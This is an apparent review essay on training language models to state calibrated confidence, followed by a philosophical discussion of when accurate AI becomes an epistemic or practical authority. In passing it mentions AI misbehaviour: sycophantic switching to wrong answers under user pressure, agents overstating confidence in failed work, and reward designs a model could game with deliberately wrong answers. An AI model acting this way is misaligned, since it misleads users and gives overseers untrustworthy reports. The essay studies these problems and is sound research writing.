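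Fine-tuning made the model's stated confidence more useful for deciding when to look up an answer. In one test, a model looked up the answer to a trivia question only if its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0% or 100%. The fine-tuned model's share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often it searched. When it looked up 58% of the questions, its accuracy improved by 95% as much as it would have if it had looked up all of them.

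*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning did not fix overconfidence. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, were about 3% more accurate than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but most of their confidences stayed near 100%, as in the original models.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that reinforcement learning raises confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%, as measured from token probabilities. They also asked the model to state its confidence on five mathematics tests. After training, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% and calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532,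 where 0.5 is chance. The stated confidence was therefore closer to the success rate on average but almost useless for finding mistakes.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depends on stated confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (c − z)².

The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses reward when it is confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a correct one. The table shows the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

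| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The model now gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

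A reward based on the Brier score alone would let a model get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding the logarithmic score, instead of the Brier score, to a reward for correctness can create the same problem, because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. An honest report of 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

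Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. It wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

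| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the results are consistent with a model that states 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Adding a Brier term to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

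On unfamiliar questions, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while the Brier term roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

A second experiment, which trained the model on mathematics, had similar results. The Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Showing the model 500 examples of how to analyze uncertainty before this training lowered the errors further, to 0.08 and 0.18, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

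The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. These results fit what Lee suggests, citing Xie and colleagues' account: a prompt can bring out calibration a model already has but cannot create it.

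### The cost in accuracy

Later studies also find that the reward affects calibration, but differ on the trade-offs. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on mathematics problems. A small Qwen model was most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, and well calibrated with Brier-type rewards.

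Ma and colleagues found that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward had 32.8% accuracy on one set of competition problems, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO. They argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other because, in an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

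Averaged over the five tests, the model with the Brier term got 56.5% right. The GRPO model got 60.4% right when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. Most of the 3.9-point gap between 56.5% and 60.4% may therefore come from having to state a confidence.

Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The answer's reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and it affects only the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens. It depends on how close the stated number is to a mixture of the model's success rate over several attempts at the question (the target of capability calibration) and the result of this attempt (the target of response calibration).

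With this method, the model got 60.8% of the problems right, about as many as with GRPO. Its calibration error was 0.128, only slightly better than the 0.139 for the model with the Brier term. When the group removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

One weakness is that the confidence reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts but cannot tell which ones. The target is 80% after a success and 30% after a failure, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating 80%, not 60%. Ma and colleagues' proof that their approach leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule.

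*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, with either kind of reward, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If every sampled answer states 95% confidence, the model has no example in which 60% earned a higher reward. This could be a serious limitation, since Dai and Wang found that models concentrate on a few round numbers.

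### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also gets extra information, such as a worked solution. The student attempts a question, and training brings its probability for each token closer to the teacher's.

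Training a student model to imitate a teacher that has read the solution works well for the reasoning but not for the confidence. The teacher is right to be almost certain, but a student that can solve the question 40% of the time learns to state the same certainty without having the solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the extra information helps, the teacher's average chance of success is higher than the student's, which makes it too high a target for the student's confidence.

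To fix this, they replace the teacher's stated confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each question several times, usually eight, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight are right, the confidence in the training example becomes 37.5%. The rest of the example stays the same, so the student still learns the teacher's reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions.

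| Training | Right | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 90% | 0.587 |
| Distillation with example solutions | 49.1% | 97% | 0.486 |
| The same, with the remedy | 50.0% | 38% | 0.266 |
| Distillation with successful attempts | 80.6% | 94% | 0.157 |
| The same, with the remedy | 80.3% | 77% | 0.141 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, distillation raised mean confidence but raised accuracy more, so overconfidence fell from 59 percentage points to 48 with example solutions and to 13 with successful attempts. They nevertheless say that distillation made overconfidence worse. The remedy reduced calibration error in both cases, although it left the model distilled with example solutions underconfident by 12 points.

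The stronger evidence of harm comes from a test of choosing and calling software tools. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model stated strictly higher confidence in a right call than in a wrong one. Distillation with example solutions reduced this rate from 40% to 9% because the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every call. The remedy raised the rate to 56%. In one selected case, both versions of the model added unnecessary settings to a request for a Bible verse. The version trained without the remedy stated 100% confidence in its faulty call, and the version trained with it stated 10%.

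On the chemistry questions, training with Damani and colleagues' reward gave about the same calibration error as the remedy (0.143), but only 65.8% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for ordinary GRPO. This loss of accuracy is much larger than Damani and colleagues found, so it seems to depend on the model and the task.

The calibration that Zhang and colleagues' method teaches carried over unevenly to new tasks, though they describe it as a general skill. When the model was trained on tools, its calibration error on chemistry was 0.358 with the method and 0.599 without it. When it was trained on chemistry, its error on tools was 0.307 with the method and 0.329 without it. The chemistry-trained model that used the method was still 95% confident on average on tools and right 65% of the time.

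### What a model computes and what it reports

A model's internal activity may contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not convey. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to detect from this activity whether statements were true. Orgad and colleagues found internal signals of truthfulness that can reveal errors not apparent from the model's output.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning can widen the gap between how well a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence predict its mistakes. The AUROC fell during training from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. Since 0.5 is chance level, stated confidence lost most of its already limited information about mistakes, while token probabilities kept most of theirs.

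But these signals are not always easy to read. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA but only 0.52 on mathematics, perhaps because the model had usually settled on an answer before writing it down. On mathematics, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity reached 0.65, and a second language model trained to judge the written solutions reached 0.78.

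Some researchers argue that models should convey their uncertainty even if they can't fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They think models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, rather than by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. A model that declined often enough to avoid every error would also withhold many right answers. Users could still benefit from doubtful answers if the model qualified them suitably, and an agent could use the same uncertainty to decide when to search.

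*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to state a confidence for each sentence. The main reward depends on how closely that number matches the model's consistency over repeated samples. A confidence that matches consistency can still mislead when the model repeats the same mistake every time. The training also rewards factual calibration, which should limit this problem, but gives it less weight.

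Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model's stated confidence is only more generated text. They argue that the model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. Developers can correct the stated confidence levels with outside data, but the correction may fail when conditions change. All three authors work for a company and argue for a rival type of model trained directly on numerical records.

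The objection is a fair description of pretraining, but generated text can carry information if training ties it to results. The Brier term and Zhang and colleagues' remedy both do this, and the models' stated confidence became much more informative. The warning about changed conditions has better support. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions and the poor transfer from chemistry to tools suggest that the models partly learned which numbers suited the training questions.

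### Equal accuracy, unequal calibration

Commercial models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, which suggests that calibration is partly a separate training target. Zhang and colleagues gave their chemistry questions to 12 leading models, including the eight below.

| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 |
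| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 100% | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100% | 0.433 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B all got between 71% and 73% of the questions right, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than all four but better calibrated than all except GPT-5.4. The companies do not disclose enough about their training to explain these differences.

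The most accurate model in Zhang and colleagues' table was also the best calibrated, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The table therefore does not support their description of the pattern as a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". A single chemistry test is also a narrow basis for ranking models. Opus 4.6, for example, was almost perfectly calibrated on this test but underconfident on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions.

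Comparisons within model families suggest that size alone helps mainly by raising accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 7 percentage points more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model and had a calibration error 5 points lower, but its AUROC was barely different (0.810 versus 0.806). The larger of two Gemma 3 models from Google improved on the smaller by about 10 points in both accuracy and calibration error, and its AUROC was modestly higher (0.786 versus 0.749).

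Greater capability seems to help more when training gives the model a suitable target for its confidence. Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. With ordinary distillation, mean confidence stayed near 100% at every size. When training used a suitable target, confidence rose along with accuracy, and larger models were better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The smallest model became too cautious. About 58% of its answers were right, but its average confidence was about 30%.

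## When being right makes a source an authority

A good record is a strong reason to believe a source, but it doesn't by itself show that people should set aside their own knowledge and judgment, and it doesn't give the source the right to make decisions for them. This holds even if training produces a model that is usually right and reports its uncertainty accurately.

### Information, knowledge and authority

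On the usual philosophical view, knowing something requires believing it, and the belief must be true for reasons other than luck. A drug handbook contains thousands of correct doses but doesn't know any of them, because a book has no beliefs. A student who guesses the right dose doesn't know it either, because the guess was right by luck.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has a great many true beliefs about a subject, and more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people. Epistemic authority, by contrast, depends on who is asking. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) mentions a grandmother who is no expert on fish but can tell her grandchild how they breathe. An expert who can't or won't explain anything to laypeople may not be an authority for them. In Jäger's fullest definition, the listener must correctly believe that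 the source is able and prepared to help them learn something, and the source must have this ability because it is in a much better position to know. A source that is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

Practical authority is the right to decide or to be obeyed. In Joseph Raz's influential account, one person normally has this authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first than by deciding alone. Practical and epistemic authority often go together, as when a town puts a fire chief in charge because she knows about fires. But a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is almost certainly right that they need it, and a chatbot that outperformed every surgeon would have no more right to decide for the patient than the surgeon has.

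The table applies these distinctions to three hard cases and, for comparison, to the fire chief.

| Source | Has the information | Knows it | Expert | Epistemic authority for a layperson | Practical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate oracle that can't explain itself | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | For answers, but not for understanding | No |
| Drug handbook | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No |
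| Virologist asked about tax law | No more than most people | No more than most people | No | No | No |
| Fire chief at a fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People can behave like the oracle too. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. The instruction may have been all he needed to reach his destination, but he couldn't learn from it how to plan the next flight. Jäger contrasts this with a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but helps others see how the reasons for and against it fit together. A student and a pilot in mid-air could therefore have good reason to treat the same oracle differently.

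Philosophers disagree about whether a handbook can be an authority. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, allows that even a GPS can be one, though she thinks authority between people adds something important. Jäger considers the authority of books and instruments secondary to that of the people who produce them.

People can usually tell when a virologist has started talking about tax law. But a chatbot answers questions about antibiotics, taxes and flights in the same fluent style, so users may not notice when it moves to a subject on which it is unreliable. Claude Opus 5, for example, was much less reliable on travel bookings than on retail tasks.

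### The argument for preemption

Suppose a doctor accepts that an AI system is an authority on antibiotic doses. According to the view called preemption, its answer should replace her own reasons for believing that a dose is right or wrong, not join them. Zagzebski defended this view for human authorities in a 2012 book, adapting Raz's theory of political authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a version for AI systems before rejecting it. From the doctor's point of view, the argument is:

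1. The system is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. I have good reason to believe this.
3. If I weigh my own reasons against its answers, I will be right less often than it is.
4. I should therefore let its answers replace my own reasons.

The doctor doesn't have to forget her own reasons, but they no longer support her belief. The doctor's reason for believing the authority also doesn't depend on what the answer is, as Baril explains in a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. If the system had recommended twice the dose, she would have had the same reason to believe it.

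The argument is strongest against people who trust a better source only when they like its answer. Suppose the system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the doctor is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the system is right on 27 of those. If the doctor always follows the system, she is right on 90 of the 100. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right on 80.

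### Weighing a disagreement

Weighing one's own reasons doesn't have to mean overruling the source, however. Suppose the question is whether a patient needs a lower dose, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The system answers yes, and the doctor thinks no. The odds in favor of yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9,

which is a probability of about 79%. The doctor should therefore still accept the system's answer, so weighing the evidence properly does not make her right less often. It changes only how sure she should be. If she and the system both answer yes, the odds are 21 to 1 and the probability is about 95%. With preemption, she would be 90% confident in both cases.

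Jäger describes similar objections. Dormandy argues that an authority's word and an independent reason together support a belief better than the authority's word alone. Jäger and Shackel find that adopting an authority's degree of confidence generally conflicts with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities based on new evidence.

The difference matters when the doctor can wait or check. Raz had illustrated his argument with financial shares, which an investor must either sell or keep. Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, objected that a believer can also suspend judgment. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a doctor who always follows the system scores 90 − 90 = 0 on 100 questions. A doctor who follows it only when it agrees with her own judgment gets 63 right and 3 wrong and scores 63 − 27 = 36, minus a deduction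 for the effort of checking the other 34 questions.

Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgment, and that people should then suspend judgment too. This reply works only if the authority can recognize which of its answers are doubtful. Even then, the authority doesn't know that a doctor with independent experience disagrees, and that disagreement is evidence.

The system's confidence in the particular answer can reverse the result. If its answer has only a 60% chance of being right, the odds in favor of yes are

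(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.64,

or a probability of about 39%, so the doctor should now prefer her own answer.

A system that is right 90% of the time can still be less reliable than a doctor on many questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it is always right on 75 and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 25. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart does best to follow the system every time, and is right on 90 on average. If she sees an accurate confidence score for each answer, she can follow the system on the 75 and use her own judgment on the 25. If she is right on about 70% of those 25, her average rises to 92 or 93, and the system isn't an authority for her on them. To know this, she needs confidence scores that separate the safe answers from the doubtful ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

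All these figures hold only if the doctor and the system make errors independently. If the doctor learned from the same flawed source as the system, or read its answer before forming her own opinion, their agreement is weaker evidence than calculated.

### Reasons the source does not have

A system that is generally right more often than the doctor may still lack information she has, such as a new blood test result that nobody entered into it. If that result alone made her 95% sure that the answer was no, and the system, which is 90% reliable, answered yes, the chance of yes would still be only about 32%.

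Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that such a question has moved outside the authority's field. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Anyone can now check the claim, so the question no longer requires an astronomer's expertise. Jäger finds it odd that, by this reasoning, the question would also have left the astronomer's field if the layperson had seen the comet, so astronomers would lose their authority even when observation proved them right.

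Requiring good reason to trust a source raises a different problem. Jennifer Lackey points out that people who grow up among extremists will sincerely judge that extremist leaders are the best sources of truth. If they let those leaders' views replace all their own reasons, they have no way left to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that such leaders are not real authorities, since they are not in a better position to know. But the followers can't tell this, so the reply doesn't help them.

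Lange thinks AI systems make this worse, because they can shape what people see and because they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. The claim about hesitation is too strong for current chatbots, some of which decline many questions. It fits agents on long tasks better, since they often expressed high confidence in work that failed.

Preemption could have drawbacks even if it always improved accuracy. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls it a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who argued for near-total submission to a sovereign. He argues elsewhere that good teachers want pupils to see where their reasons go wrong, not to swap those reasons for the teacher's conclusion. In Lange's view, a doctor who replaces her medical reasoning with an unexplained answer loses the basis for her belief and gains nothing she can examine.

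### Lange's alternative

Lange proposes that an AI system's answer should count as one strong reason among others, which philosophers call a total evidence view. By default, the user defers to a system that has earned the status of an authority. The user withholds or reconsiders that trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
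- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

In practice, this rule is closer to preemption than it sounds. A doctor who is right 70% of the time is not comparably reliable to a system that is right 90% of the time, so she defers unless she has special information or something else is wrong. She can use the rule to decide when to stop deferring but not how confident to be, so it doesn't distinguish 79% confidence from 95%. But the rule is easier to follow than a calculation, and few users know the probabilities a calculation would need.

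Lange suggests that users who have information the system lacks can give it to the system and ask for a new assessment. This can backfire with a chatbot, because models sometimes switch to a wrong answer when a user insists on it. The answer may change because the new information mattered, or only because the user seemed to want a different answer. Stating the information without saying which answer it favors would reduce this risk.

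Lange also argues that the approach maintains professionals' skills, because they have to stay alert for signs that the system is wrong. This is plausible, but showing that the rule requires alertness doesn't show that people will stay alert. For example, a doctor who has agreed with a system a thousand times may stop looking for signs of error.

Few current AI systems qualify as authorities by Lange's standard. Image-reading systems come close if they have a narrow task, thorough clinical testing, and a way for doctors to question unusual results. The requirement of a validated area is harder for a general chatbot to meet, because people can ask it about anything.

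### Whether a machine can be an authority at all

Other critics think that AI systems cannot be authorities however accurate they become. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they do not display. But they also argue that a person who uses an AI system skillfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority, and that this hybrid is what others should trust.

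This proposal fits a patient whose doctor uses a well-tested system. It is less helpful to the doctor, who still has to decide how much to rely on the system's contribution to the partnership. Expertise is also different from authority. If the grandmother can be an authority on fish without being an expert, a system's lack of expertise does not settle whether a user should believe it.

According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Rico Hauswald argues that the definition of authority should not require beliefs. He starts from the standard view that authorities must know or understand things, which requires beliefs that language models seem to lack. Yet people's relations with chatbots resemble their relations with human authorities in several ways. One could deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or drop the requirement of beliefs,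 as Hauswald does. On his account, deferring to a model means taking its answer as a sign of the truth that is strong enough to justify adopting the belief it suggests, and the answer must be reliably related to what is true.

Mizrahi makes two arguments against this. One is that a "bullshit machine", which produces text without regard for truth, does not deserve the respect due to an authority. Hauswald replied in early 2026 with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, published in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Mizrahi's argument does not rule out a machine that is indifferent to truth but still reliable. People who do not care whether they are right will often be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust them. But researchers can measure a model's error rate directly, and rewarding correct answers can lower that rate whether or not the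 model cares about anything.

Hauswald's definition may be too broad, however. Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. One could answer this by keeping Jäger's condition that an authority must be able and prepared to help the person asking. Unlike a tree, a chatbot can adapt an explanation to a listener, though it is debatable whether it is "prepared" to do anything. Bell thinks redefining authority does little to help people decide which systems to trust. He would treat a model as if it were a human witness, then check whether the differences between the two matter to the question.

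Mizrahi also argues that a model can't be an authority because it can't take responsibility for its answers. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that a machine's statements can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Holding Large Language Models to Account* (Miller, 2023) argues instead that models could be held responsible for their errors if they can make real scientific contributions.

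Accountability gives people a motive to be careful, which makes them more likely to be right. Testing can also show that a model is likely to be right, as it does for a thermometer, which can't be held accountable either. But accountability also gives someone harmed by bad advice a person to turn to, which accuracy can't replace. It is therefore a much stronger argument against letting a model decide on a treatment than against believing what the model says about one.

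### How a novice can recognize an expert

Even if a model can be an authority, users need a way to recognize it as one. Goldman examined the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice faces two self-proclaimed experts who disagree, and knows too little about the subject to judge it directly. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, the judgment of people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

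A language model's arguments are the weakest guide to whether it is right. Goldman doubted that novices could assess technical arguments, but thought they might notice which speaker answered objections better. Language models, however, can reply fluently to almost any objection, whether or not they are right. A model can also give correct equations but a wrong dose, as Claude did for a child in the dosing study.

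Agreement among experts counts for more when they reach their views independently. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Shared errors among AI models create the same problem. Bell suggests that Goldman's tests also apply to AI systems because consensus, track record and bias are all relevant to whether a source is right, and the differences between models and people don't change this. But one difference he lists is that models have training data, and overlapping training data is a likely reason for models to agree on a mistake.

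Assessment by others works better. Patients know from a doctor's diploma and licence that qualified people have examined the doctor. Benchmarks and clinical trials can provide similar evidence about a model, if they cover the kind of question the user has and the version the user is running. A medical student who passes an examination has usually learned many things the examination didn't cover. Assuming this of a model is riskier, because its abilities can vary sharply between similar tasks.

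Lange notes that AI systems do not feel the social and economic pressures that can bias a human expert's judgment. But the companies that build chatbots have commercial interests, and training on human ratings can favor pleasing answers. A patient can ask whether a doctor owns shares in a drug company, but it is much harder for a chatbot user to find out which answers the developer rewarded in training.

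Goldman gave the most weight to an expert's past record. A novice who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. This test suits models especially well, because researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody could do with a human expert. But ordinary users rarely have these results for the version they are using and the kind of question they are asking. Trying a few questions from their own field helps, but a good result there is weak evidence of accuracy in other fields.

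Users can also ask a model the same question again in a new conversation, where it has no access to its first answer, which they can't do with a doctor. In the dosing study, ChatGPT's answers varied so widely that a user who did this could have seen something was wrong without knowing any pharmacology. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension in this whole approach between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on that authority's word. A user can reduce the tension by separating evidence about the question from evidence about the system. For example, they can set aside amateur opinions about the right dose and still pay attention to a failed test or contradictory answers from the system.

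### What users think a model knows

A model's uncertainty helps users only if they learn of it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, with people's confidence in the models' answers. They showed people the answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions included multiple-choice and short-answer ones, and the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

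People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence and the model's internal confidence. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did, a difference called the discrimination gap. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

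The group then rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example by expressing doubt when that confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed, so part of the problem was that the models' usual style of writing didn't convey the useful information they had about their own reliability.

These models are now old, and judging answers to test questions differs from acting on medical advice, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today. The remedy also depends on how well the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is equally sure of a right dose and a wrong one, rewriting its explanation can't help a doctor tell them apart. In the earlier calculation, a doctor who mistakes a 60% answer for a 90% one gives up her own answer when she should keep it.

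### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI wants a model to mention its doubts whenever they should affect what the user does, so it is more important to mention doubt about a drug dose than about a film's release date.

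The ranking discourages bluffing, but it gives an order without sizes, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, which includes admitting when it does not know something and expressing no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants Claude to follow the evidence even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. A user may then face Goldman's problem of deciding which to trust when a chatbot and a health agency disagree.

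Both companies also want their models to respect users' judgment. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks with so many people that small nudges could affect society. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, so Claude may object to a plan but has no practical authority to overrule it.

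Anthropic accepts some reliance on AI systems and compares it with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people often can't check for themselves. It considers such trust appropriate if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to that reliability. This is close to Jäger's requirement that an authority must be in a better position to know and that the listener must correctly believe so. Anthropic's standard is demanding, because users would have to trust a model less on the questions where it is weaker.

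Written norms are aims and do not show how models behave. OpenAI had published its ranking well before GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated how many of its chosen conjectures it would solve. A model whose estimates of its own ability are wrong can't report its doubts accurately, however clearly its developer asks it to.

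## Whether knowledge brings good values

More capable models usually know more about ethics, but evidence that they also behave better is mixed. Good values are the aims and dispositions that lead a system to use its knowledge well. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can know what is good and still lack good values.

### Knowledge and lying in Plato

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that no one who knows the better course takes the worse one. He thinks people who say they knew what was right but gave in to pleasure had misjudged the pleasure, because pleasures close at hand look larger than they are, as nearby objects do. Someone skilled at measuring pleasures and pains would not make this mistake, so on this view wrongdoing is a kind of error that knowledge can correct.

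In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that the person who knows the truth about a subject is also best able to lie about it. A skilled mathematician who wants to lie about three times 700 can give a wrong answer every time, while an ignorant person who tries to lie may give the right answer by accident.

The two dialogues are compatible if they concern different kinds of knowledge. Arithmetic can serve any purpose, but knowledge of what is good might determine a person's purposes. If so, the question about AI is whether greater capability brings knowledge of what is good or only more knowledge that, like arithmetic, can serve any purpose.

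### An argument from capability to goodness

A modern version of the argument in the *Protagoras* runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A more capable mind will know more of them.
3. Whoever knows a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. A more capable mind will therefore act better.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the moral motive is strong enough to outweigh competing motives. A mind could have some motive to keep a promise but a much stronger one to break it.

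*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists a similar argument from evidence about people. More intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, and cooperation is useful for almost any aim. But an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful has a reason to stop when it no longer needs anyone's help. The paper also quotes the opposing argument that sociopaths can be intelligent and understand morality without being inclined to act on it.

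### Whether there are moral truths to know

Moral anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral judgments are trying to describe objective facts, but that no such facts exist. He pointed to persistent moral disagreement and to how strange a fact would be if it could require action by itself. Other anti-realists hold that someone who says "lying is wrong" is expressing an attitude, not describing anything. On either view, a more capable mind would learn more about the consequences of lying but would not discover that lying is wrong.

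Realists reply that people also disagree about history and physics, where there are facts. They add that if objective moral requirements are too strange to exist, as Mackie argues, then so are requirements to believe what the evidence supports, yet anyone who argues from evidence assumes that those exist.

One could also give up the claim that there are objective moral truths and argue only that a capable mind would learn what people would agree on after careful thought. This gives the mind something to know, but it makes the premise about motivation harder to defend, because what people would agree on is a fact about people, and a con artist could use it to deceive them.

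### Whether a more capable mind would know them

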